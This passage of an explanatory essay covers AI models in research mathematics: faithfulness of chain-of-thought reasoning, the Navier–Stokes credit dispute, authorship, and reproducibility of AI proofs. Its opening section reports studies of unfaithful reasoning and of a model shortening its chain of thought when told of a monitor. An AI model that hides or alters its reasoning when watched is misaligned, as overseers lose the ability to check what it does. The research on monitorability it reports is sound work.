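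Young cites an earlier experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A mathematician's suggestions are meant to be helpful, so if other models behave the same way, a chain of thought that never mentions a suggestion is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests faithfulness by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changes. On simple tasks, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. The paper calls the rest "decorative". That may be too harsh, because when a person makes the same point twice, deleting either sentence also leaves the conclusion unchanged. The tasks were school mathematics and judging whether a text was positive or negative, which a strong model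 can probably do with hardly any written reasoning. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, relied more on what they wrote.

A research proof is much longer, so a model probably needs to write more of it down, though that need may be shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. An internal version of Astra produced the ten August proofs, so the narrations may be retellings of written reasoning that was already incomplete.

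The evidence from other companies is mixed. Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful thinking, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible but harder to monitor than before. Davies and Bearman note that outsiders struggle to reproduce any of these findings because the companies mostly use private tests.

Even if a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, the transcript still shows who sent which message. Faithfulness matters more for claims about how a model finds its ideas. Shankar's view that the model's thoughts on the unit distance problem might be a sign of good intuition, for example, depends on whether those written thoughts led to the proof.

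### Writing for an audience

Someone who expects to publish a chat may write more carefully, or start a new chat to leave out a naive question. What they are tempted to change depends on what they want to show. A company that wants to show a model working alone has a reason to keep hints out of its prompts, while a mathematician may prefer to appear to be directing the work.

Sometimes there is good evidence that a person wasn't performing for readers, though it is hard to prove that someone was. Aaronson posted the nine prompts only when readers asked for them, and in the last one he admits to being lost. Rybin typed "You should do a breakthrough", which presumably wasn't meant to impress other mathematicians. Comparing chats like these with ones that people planned to publish would be a reasonable way to estimate the effect of expecting an audience, provided both groups involved similar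 problems.

Being observed may change what models write, too. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that merely telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

The people who publish their chats are also unusual. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that mathematically sophisticated users are behind many AI solutions, and Aaronson, Ryu and Tao certainly fit that description. The MathConverse chats, which came from recruited participants, contain many more ordinary difficulties. Published research chats therefore probably overstate how well a typical user can steer a model. They may understate how much a model can do for someone who doesn't steer at all, because few people would publish such a chat unless the model solved something.

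### Are the records too biased to use?

There is a good case for ignoring the records altogether. Tao objects that most of the public evidence about AI and mathematics comes from outside "controlled scientific conditions". People often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the computing used. Researchers can correct for a bias if they know its size, but here they may not even know its direction. Leaving out human thought makes the model's share of the work look larger, while leaving out the model's reasoning can make the human's share look larger, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. More published successes from the same kinds of people wouldn't help, because they would have the same problem.

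On this view, researchers should choose the problems in advance, run every model under the same published conditions and report all the results, as Adamczewski and Bloom did.

Published chats can't reliably show how often models supply the decisive idea, or how much steering a typical success requires. But many claims about AI research are about a single result, or are claims that something never happens, and one message can be enough to refute them. If a company announces that its model proved a theorem with no human input, but the log contains a prompt that suggests the main lemma, the announcement is false, however unusual the log may be. Similarly, Aaronson's chat refutes the claim that models never provide a decisive step, even if a hundred other people had useless chats and deleted them.

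A log is much weaker evidence that there was no human input. Even if none of its messages contains a hint, someone may have given one in an earlier session or in instructions that readers can't see. A controlled run is stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom published their software, gave the agent no network access and didn't guide it, so their two benchmark successes are strong evidence that Astra can settle an open problem by itself once people have stated it precisely.

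According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that a single prompt to a single agent produced most of the results in its October release. If the full log for one result contained a second prompt with mathematical advice, that result would be an exception, but a few exceptions wouldn't refute a claim about most of the results. Testing the claim would take the logs for all 372 groups or for a random sample of them, because a few logs that OpenAI chose itself couldn't confirm it.

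## How should credit be divided when the record is private or disputed?

On 8 September 2026, a month before its October release, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced results on closely related problems. They had worked with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI's proof set off a bitter argument about who deserves credit for the proofs, and most of the messages that could help settle it are private.

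### The approach both sides built on

The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. An outside force may push the fluid if it is also smooth. Most experts left the force out because they assumed it made no difference, according to Scientific American. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa realized that the force might be the way to produce a singularity.

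Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they add up infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved by itself, to get a total that has a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction, but the force they needed was rough. Smooth layers can add up to something rough, as in a simpler sum of waves with heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where each wave is four times as tightly packed as the one before. The heights add up to 1, but the steepest slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, which grow without limit, so the finished curve is jagged.

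Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year trying to get the same kind of breakdown from a smooth force, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the statement he published with the results, Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea. Progress was slow until 15 August, when he and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations. Lean verified it on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned to spend weeks making it readable, but rushed it out after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized for the write-up, which he called "AI slop".

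### What OpenAI's staff decided

OpenAI gives its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, staff heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and it was doing unusually well on their tests, so they tried it on every Millennium problem still open and a few others. The agents worked in groups, sent each other messages, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

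The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. The human decisions that OpenAI reports fit in a short table:

| What staff did | What mathematical help it gave |
|---|---|
| Chose the Millennium problems after hearing the rumors | None that OpenAI reports |
| Gave separate groups different official versions: A and B, where the flow always stays smooth, or C and D, where it can break down | Told each group which answer to try to prove |
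| Set easier problems too, including one on the Euler equations | A stepping stone |
| Moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes after about 100 agents had solved the Euler problem | None directly, but a judgment about which problem was most promising |
| Put the Euler solution in those agents' prompts | A worked solution to a related problem, found by other agents |
| Switched to a newer version of the model partway through | None |
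| Encouraged groups to try different approaches | Very little |
| Used Codex to combine the groups' most useful insights and passed them on | A selection of ideas, all from the agents |

The winning group was among those that received combined insights.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote in his first message to Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck has confirmed the message is real. Buckmaster wrote that the claim of very little human input turned out not to be true. By his account, OpenAI first told him on a call that the model had received only the problem statement. As Bubeck's colleagues sent in corrections, he says, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, had started with easier problems, and had used Codex to write even the prompt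 they showed him.

The two sides disagree more about how to describe what happened than about what happened. OpenAI's published account includes most of the decisions that Buckmaster complained about. The staff gave a good deal of direction, but neither account suggests that they supplied a step of the proof. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed much mathematics. "Very little human input" is a fair description of the mathematical ideas, but it is misleading if input also includes choosing where thousands of agents should work and what they should read.

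Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the proof depended on those decisions, because the company hasn't reported a run in which the groups didn't share insights. If the winning group would have succeeded without the other groups' insights, the proof would belong at Level A on Google DeepMind's autonomy scale.

### Two accounts of one weekend

After Lean had accepted its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI proposed a joint release to the pair because the rumor had led it to believe that they had solved the same problem. They had actually solved the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster and Bubeck spoke twice on Sunday 6 September, without Alpöge, and their accounts of what was said differ greatly.

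Buckmaster says he was offered two options. He and Alpöge could publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day, or Buckmaster alone could write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge the internal model. He also says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking for Alpöge's name to be removed from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that it seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck has apologized for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations, which Buckmaster took as a threat. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account.

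The accounts do agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster authorship of a paper about a proof he hadn't found and hadn't seen. Bubeck's first message had already promised that "all the academic accolades" would go to the pair. In most priority disputes both sides want the credit, but here OpenAI tried to give some of it away and Buckmaster refused. If he had accepted, the author list would have been a very poor guide to who did the work.

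The main dispute is whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work contributed to OpenAI's proof. Who proved which theorem is less disputed. OpenAI recognizes that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It claims credit for the Navier–Stokes result and for a version of the Euler problem without a force, and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Buckmaster's one substantial reason for suspicion was that almost nobody else he knew of was trying to use a smooth force, and he didn't think a model would find that approach within days from the problem statement alone. But official versions C and D of the problem allow a smooth force, and OpenAI says it assigned all four versions, so some of the agents would have considered forces anyway.

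The similarity of the proofs is also weak evidence. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method like the pair's, while OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly". Both can be true, since two proofs can use the same strategy but carry it out differently. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the strategy, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have learned it without seeing anything private. Scientific American also reported that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the pair's method, but he wrote in his statement that he didn't know how the model had found its proof or whether anyone had used his data, and that he was accusing nobody.

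The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, which raises the question of whether OpenAI used them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks "de-identified data derived from their usage" is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule this out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the drafts trained the model. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) raises the broader worry of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

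### What would a dated record have settled?

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts and, later, the proof. That is to its credit, but an offer to two people during a tense negotiation does not replace a public record. If OpenAI had published every human prompt and agent message on 8 September, with the time each was sent, readers could have checked when the work began, whether any prompt suggested using a force or adding up layers, and whether the winning agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers before proposing a similar method. They could also have judged the amount of human input.

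Even a log of the prompts would not show what OpenAI's staff had heard before they typed anything. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had acted on "rumors on the internet". The mathematical physicist Peter Woit looked for these rumors, and the earliest public one he found appeared on 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it started work. The staff may have heard the rumor privately, and it may have included something about the method.

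The rumor also had some value. A mathematician who hears that someone else has solved a problem learns that it is probably solvable, which may be reason enough to spend a few million dollars on it. This rumor was false, since nobody had yet solved Navier–Stokes, but it had the same effect.

Influence through training is the hardest to trace. If the pair's drafts had been in the training data, the model could have learned their strategy and used it without any agent mentioning where it came from. A search of the training data could show whether the drafts were there, but not whether they affected the result. Testing that would mean retraining the model without them and repeating the whole effort several times, which nobody is likely to pay for with a model of this size.

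The two sides could settle part of the question without publishing any mathematics. TNW lists the facts that matter, starting with which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI was allowed to train on data from them. If it was not, and it followed its own rules, the drafts could not have influenced the model through training.

A dated record could have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge too, but only if nobody else could read it yet. Publishing their chats in August would have given any company with enough computing power the chance to finish the work first. They could instead have published a digital fingerprint of their Lean file, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents but would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. Once they released the file, anyone could have recomputed the code and confirmed that the pair had that exact proof in August.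 That might have given them the time they wanted for the write-up, but it would not have shown who or what had found the proof.

Disputes like this are older than AI. In a comment on Woit's blog, the computer scientist Peter Shor recalls someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a paper with a similar result. The first person could do little about it. Shor thinks the truth about the Navier–Stokes case may eventually come out because so many people are watching.

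### Woit's demand for the prompts

In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) wants mathematicians to adopt a rule from experimental science. Anyone who gets a result with AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, even if the proof is correct and Lean has accepted it. For Navier–Stokes, Woit asked OpenAI which agents and training data it used, and what prompts it sent and when.

The answers would help establish who has priority, and other mathematicians could adopt whatever methods worked. The answers could also affect what deserves publication. Woit thinks a result from the prompt "solve problem X" should not be treated like one based on original human insight.

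The best objection came from a commenter called Andrew, who pointed out that no journal asks human mathematicians for a reproducible account of their inspiration, even when the decisive idea comes during a chore after years of thought. He argued that a proof a computer can verify is already easier to check than most human work, so it seems odd to ask for more. Woit replied that mathematicians need to know how the new tools produce results before they can decide how to deal with them, and that this, not reproducibility, is the reason for asking.

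Andrew is right that the prompts are irrelevant to whether the theorem is true, but the comparison with people is weaker when it comes to credit. No one has a log of the thoughts that led a person to an idea, whereas OpenAI presumably has the prompts and the agents' messages and is choosing to withhold them. OpenAI also made claims about the process in its announcement, including how many agents worked on the proof and how long they took, so it can reasonably expect people to ask for the evidence.

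A commenter who signs as S raised the more practical problem that mathematicians have little power to make companies comply. Even a complete academic boycott would cost OpenAI and Anthropic only a small part of their revenue. In the same discussion, a commenter called AMM complained that Alpöge has published no prompts or transcripts for several of the results he obtained with Claude. If Woit's rule is good, it has to apply to both sides of this dispute. OpenAI's own mathematical advisers have since also asked for the release of such details.

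### Who should sign the paper?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, is the best-known attempt to keep people at the center of mathematics. It grew out of a workshop with about 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes its 11 pages of principles and recommendations, which include that authors disclose their use of AI. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, reports that the declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

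The case for human authors is mainly about responsibility, because somebody has to answer questions about a paper and correct or withdraw it if it is wrong. But sometimes no person supplied any of the mathematics, as with Liam Price's single prompt. If only people can have credit, then either nobody gets it for the central idea or the person who typed the question does, and neither seems right. A company can also take responsibility without naming a person, as OpenAI did when it found an error and withdrew three of its October papers.

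A company's name on a paper at least tells readers whom to hold responsible. But the mathematician David Harvey doubts that most of the employees behind OpenAI's October papers understood what they were releasing. His *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) examines one of those papers, which gives a faster way to multiply large numbers than most experts thought possible. A company's name means less when nobody behind it can explain the argument. It also hides individual contributions, so readers couldn't tell if one employee had suggested the key step of a proof and the rest had only kept the servers running.

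Listing Claude as an author accurately reflects where most of the mathematics came from. One objection is that a model can't take responsibility for the work. It won't find a mistake next year unless someone asks it to look, and by then Anthropic may have replaced it. Claude is also a product, so listing it as an author advertises it. And if Claude is the only author listed, readers don't learn who chose the question.

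Harvey suspects that this argument will soon be out of date. Universities have stopped accepting written assignments from undergraduates because they can't tell who wrote them, and Harvey expects people to stop taking humans seriously as authors of mathematics papers for the same reason. Harvey also calls the question of who got there first "an irrelevant detail". That may be true for mathematics as a body of knowledge, but it is less true for a young mathematician who needs a job, since mathematicians haven't agreed on anything that could replace authorship in hiring.

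One author line can't do all of these jobs. *7-adic Galois representations of elliptic curves over the rationals via Kummer descent* (2026) handles this sensibly by listing its human authors in the byline and adding a section on where the ideas came from. The paper credits Claude Opus 5 with a helpful new way to see the curves, and Claude Fable 5.1 with noticing that the authors had misread an earlier result and were duplicating some of its work.

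### Should people lose credit for what a model could have done?

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a stricter standard in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). Guo would judge a paper as a human contribution only after subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organization of a theory. Guo also gives credit for taking responsibility for the mathematics.

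Under this rule, Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen would get no credit for the function in their quantum proof, even if they had thought of it themselves, because GPT-5 could find it in half an hour. They would still get credit for asking the question and for much of the surrounding argument, unless a model could do that too.

The proposal's great strength is that it removes the reason to hide AI use. Guo points out that nobody can reliably detect AI from prose style, so a rule that penalized only those who admitted using it would reward dishonesty. If evaluators subtract the same things from every paper, an author gains nothing by pretending to have done a routine calculation alone.

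But the amount evaluators subtract for standard tools depends on the date. On 8 September the model that solved Navier–Stokes was not a standard tool, because only OpenAI had it. Once anyone can use a model that strong, evaluators will have to subtract far more from every paper. Fixing the baseline at the date of submission would help, but a mathematician who worked on a proof by hand for two years could still lose most of the credit because a company released a new model the week before.

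It is also hard to decide what a model can reproduce. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of ten, a single run will probably fail, but 50 independent runs have a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Whether the mathematician keeps the credit depends on how many runs the evaluator does. The test also needs a model that hasn't seen the proof and a prompt that doesn't already include the mathematician's contribution. For example, giving the model the exact lemma to prove would hide the human work of discovering that the lemma was needed.

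### Is prompting like buying a paper?

Giovanni Mongardi doubts that anyone can claim authorship of a result that AI can prove. In a comment that the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted in October, Mongardi compares two people. The first buys a finished paper, and perhaps rewrites it and learns what is in it. Everyone considers that unacceptable. The second gives a known question to a model, understands the answer and writes it up, which some mathematicians accept. Mongardi argues that nobody could tell the two apart.

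*Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (November 2026) comes close to the second case. It is about points on certain curves that return to their starting place after a fixed number of steps. GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematics in the first version of the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the proof, repeated the relevant calculations and drafted the manuscript. The human author then went through the manuscript line by line, rewrote most of it, and takes full responsibility for it. The author also has AI-generated proofs for four more cases and is waiting to understand and verify them before publishing.

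The strongest reply to Mongardi is that buying a paper is wrong because the buyer lies by presenting someone else's work as their own. Readers of the November paper know exactly which models did what, so nobody has deceived them. The author has also delayed the other results to understand them first, which a paper mill's customer has no reason to do.

This reply answers the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't fully restore the claim to authorship. By the author's own account, the proof came from GPT-6.1 Sol. The author can claim the checking, the rewriting and the responsibility, which used to belong to the person who found the proof. Publishing the transcript would show that the author had prompted a model rather than paid a ghostwriter, but it would not increase the author's share of the ideas.

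The checking and rewriting may still deserve more credit than Mongardi's comparison allows. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, writing as guests on Terence Tao's blog, distinguish an answer from a solution. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) requires a solution to be correct and to give mathematicians ideas they can understand and use. The Clay Institute similarly says that a Navier–Stokes proof should give "not only certitude, but also understanding". By that standard, a person who turns an unreadable proof into a clear one has done part of the solving. Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to do this when the news leaked.

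The argument's weakness is that models can explain things too. Claude drafted the November manuscript, and the author doesn't say how much of the final clarity comes from the rewriting. If models become better than people at explaining, people will earn less of this kind of credit too. De Toffoli and Duede accept that AI may one day produce intelligible proofs, but reply that mathematics also includes asking new questions and building theories.

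### Debts that a model doesn't mention

People argued about whether OpenAI owed credit to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but both groups clearly owed more to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reported that both efforts relied heavily on the pair's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, but OpenAI named neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa in the main text of its announcement. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, though he said he was happy for Buckmaster.

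Even a generous acknowledgment may not be enough. AMM, the commenter who criticized Alpöge, thought Buckmaster should have invited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to collaborate instead of using models to overtake them. Mathematicians have always been free to build on published work without asking, but the originators used to have a head start of years, which a model can now reduce to weeks.

Borrowed ideas are harder to trace when they come from a model, because models don't keep a record of which texts they learned an idea from. The referees in First Proof's second batch caught one system following a published proof almost line by line without citing it, but most borrowing is less obvious. Sometimes the people presenting a result have to add a source later. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function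 all lie on one line. Claude raised the proportion proven to lie on it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 11 August, Anthropic said that Claude had combined a result by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with work by Bombieri. By 30 August, it had also credited results by Aryan, whose contribution was missing from the first version even though the mathematics was the same.

A complaint about elliptic curves is harder to judge. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists look for solutions where x and y are both fractions. A simple construction with straight lines produces more of these points from a few starting ones. The rank is the number of independent starting points the curve needs, and high ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record didn't reach 29 until 2024. In August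 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used an internal version of Claude and a "relatively simple prompt".

People already credit these curves in different ways. Bischoff's headline credits the record to AI. *Rank ≥ 31*, part of a list of records that Andrej Dujella maintains, credits "Alpöge - Howell (2026)" and does not mention Claude. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) names the two people and adds that Claude helped.

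In October the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained that all of this left out other people. In a video that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, he said someone had needed to "reverse engineer" Claude's examples to reveal that they exploited work by Elkies, some of it with Zev Klagsbrun. He doesn't say in the quoted remark who did this or how.

The complaint is plausible. Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, writes that, as far as he knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from a single surface. This surface can be sliced into elliptic curves, a few of which have very high rank. Elkies described it in 2007 but did not print its equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. In August 2026 Michael Rubinstein reconstructed the equation with help from Claude and Grok, so models could clearly exploit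 this work by then. He emailed the equation to Elkies one day before the first curve of rank 30 appeared, which Elkies calls a coincidence.

But Elkies also checked the new curves of rank 30 and 31 and found that neither is a slice of the surface as he had cut it. That rules out the simplest kind of borrowing, a search by Claude through Elkies's own family of curves. Claude could still have cut the same surface in another way or applied the same search methods to a different surface. By 25 August, Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method. Lozano-Robledo may well be right, but Elkies's check doesn't settle the complaint.

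The curve of rank 31 does have a dated public record. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* shows that Howell submitted it on 23 August 2026 at 20:02 UTC, along with 31 points that anyone can check. The entry has no account of how Claude found the curve, so it doesn't help settle the complaint. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that by 17 October Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had broken the rank record with a curve of rank at least 32.

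Researchers can credit earlier work without knowing what influenced a model. *Elliptic curves with torsion Z/5Z* (2026), a short paper on a related family of curves, presents a construction its authors found using Claude and states that the construction followed ideas of Jaswal. They could say so because they had directed the work. When nobody knows where a model got an idea, its users can still search for the closest earlier work and cite it. Mathematicians already do this when they discover that someone else had the same idea first, whether or not they had read the earlier paper.

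## Can others repeat or audit the work from the record?

People who want to check a result, repeat a discovery or audit the authors' account of who did what need different things from a record:

| Aim | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Check the result | The exact statement, the proof or object, and any program that tests it |
| Repeat the discovery | The model version, every prompt, the settings and tools, and the number of attempts |
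| Audit the account | All the messages with their dates, including those from abandoned sessions |

The Jacobian counterexample was easy to check. Ramos and colleagues needed only the map to verify it in Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. But nobody could repeat or audit the discovery, because Alpöge had published neither the prompt nor Claude's output, as Monash Lens pointed out in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, couldn't tell how anyone had found the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he works out a method that uses only simple mathematics and no AI. Other mathematicians can learn from that method, but it isn't evidence of how Claude found the map.

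*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent built on Claude, is unusually clear about the difference between checking results and repeating the work. For each result, the team deposited the solution, a program that verifies it, the task text, and the agents' notebooks and search code. Anyone can check the results without the team's software. But the team warns that running a session again "will produce different proposals", and it reports only one sequence of sessions per problem.

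### Why the same prompt can fail

A model usually gives different answers when run twice on the same prompt. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If a model is equally likely to start with "Suppose the claim is true" and "Suppose the claim is false", two runs can argue from opposite assumptions.

*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) measures how much runs can differ. A model repeatedly revised a proof to make a constant smaller, and an evaluator accepted or rejected each revision. The team ran this process five times with the same model, plan and evaluator. The least successful run reduced the constant from about 8.2 × 10¹⁴ to 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and the most successful run reached a value roughly 600,000 times smaller than that. Yet all five runs produced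 the same way of splitting the constant into three parts, so the main idea was much easier to repeat than the final number.

The model may also have changed. A product name like ChatGPT covers a series of different models, and companies eventually retire the old ones. Other models are never public. Even when the right model is available, its answer can depend on information the user never sees, such as the company's instructions or details saved from earlier chats.

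Yichen Huang avoided most of these problems in an experiment on the sum-product conjecture. If you add every pair from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, including each number with itself, you get seven different sums, and multiplying the same pairs gives nine different products. The conjecture was that for a large set of numbers, at least one of these two counts must be close to the square of the set's size. Thomas Bloom and three colleagues disproved it for real numbers in May 2026, and Huang wanted to know whether a public model could have done so first.

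In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang used a dated version of the model that OpenAI had released before the human proof appeared, and turned off web search, so the model could not have read the proof in training or during the run. Huang published the settings, all the outputs, and the three prompts, which asked for a plan, then a proof, then a critical review. Some settings, including the one that controls randomness, stayed at their default values, so others can reproduce them only while OpenAI keeps the same defaults.

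Seven of the eight runs succeeded, though in different ways. Five of the seven proofs build the set from units, which are integers whose reciprocals are also integers in the same number system, and the other two don't use units. Someone who repeats the experiment should therefore expect a correct proof, but probably not one of Huang's.

Huang could not do the same for Alpöge's earlier AI proof of the theorem, because the exact model and agent were private and Alpöge had not reported the success rate or the cost. GPT-5.5 Pro also disproved the conjecture in a public transcript, but Huang doesn't count that disproof as autonomous because one of the prompts included the unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach.

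### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose a model solves a problem in one run out of twenty. A single run fails 95% of the time, and *n* independent runs all fail with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this probability has to be no more than 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so the answer is 59 runs. Other success rates give very different numbers:

| Success rate per run | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success |
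|---|---|
| 7 in 8 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

Someone who tries the one-in-twenty prompt ten times and gets nothing has little reason to doubt the original claim, since all ten runs would fail about 60% of the time even if the claim were true. Continuing to 59 runs could cost up to $17,700 at $300 per run, the budget that Adamczewski and Bloom set for their Erdős problems.

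A reader also needs to know the success rate to use the table. If an author tried a prompt many times and published only the run that worked, the reader can't tell whether to plan for two runs or 299. Reporting one success in twenty runs helps a great deal, although the true rate could plausibly be 1% or 20%. If 59 reruns all fail, the rate is probably below one in twenty, but that doesn't show that the original run never happened.

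### Two tests of the Jacobian counterexample

After Alpöge's announcement, an OpenAI researcher published a prompt that led an internal version of Codex to essentially the same map. This is some evidence that Claude was not the only model capable of finding it. But by then the existence of a counterexample was public, and knowing that one existed could have helped.

Knowing the answer most obviously helps by telling a person to ask for a counterexample instead of a proof. The prompt in Huang's experiment gave the model the same kind of help by stating the theorem and describing it as "recently proved". Huang replies that someone who didn't know the answer could have told some runs to prove the conjecture and others to disprove it, at about twice the cost. If one in twenty attempts at a disproof succeeded, that would mean 118 runs instead of 59. This is a good reply if the only hint is whether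 to prove or disprove the conjecture.

The Jacobian map could have revealed much more. Anyone who had seen it knew that three variables were enough, that the polynomials needed no degree higher than seven, and that three inputs could share one output. A prompt that used any of these facts could narrow the search by far more than half. Even a prompt without such hints might be the last of many, because someone who knows an answer exists has good reason to keep rewriting the prompt until it works.

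The close match between the maps is also hard to interpret. Two models might find the same map because it is the simplest one, or because the second model had access to the first one's answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the internal Codex to settle this. A better test would be to take a model from before the announcement, turn off its web access, and ask it to prove or disprove the conjecture without suggesting how many variables to use. The testers would also need to report every run.

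*How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* shows how easily hints can be adjusted until a rerun succeeds. SonOfLilit gave one copy of Claude Fable the map that refutes the conjecture and asked it to write a guide to finding the map without giving the answer away. A second copy then tried to follow the guide. SonOfLilit removed details if the second copy found the task too easy and added hints if it found the task too hard. This was a sensible way to pursue SonOfLilit's goal of finding the intuition behind the map, but it provides very little evidence about how likely Claude was to find the map without a guide.

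The data scientist Max Woolf tested whether models could check the map, which is much easier than finding it. Woolf gave it to 14 models from different companies, without web search, and told them it might be a counterexample. Seven confirmed it, and five rejected it on the grounds that the determinant wasn't constant. One ran out of space before answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 treated the counterexample as already known and requested more information. Woolf then tried again, this time telling the models that the formula came from a cat jumping on the keyboard. GLM 5.2, which had rejected the map the first time, seems to have accepted it the second time.

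All five rejections were wrong. The determinant is a polynomial, and a computer algebra program can expand it and show that every term cancels except −2. The program will give the same answer every time, so it is a better check than a chatbot for a reader who has the map. The models may have rejected the claim because the conjecture was still open when they were trained, and a stranger who claims to have solved a famous problem is usually mistaken. They may instead have made errors in the algebra, and Woolf's test can't distinguish between these explanations.

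### What authors disclose now

Few mathematicians publish anything as detailed as Huang's prompts. Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University looked at every new paper in two areas of mathematics, classical analysis and representation theory, that appeared on the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026. There were 152 of them. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) gives these results:

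| AI statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
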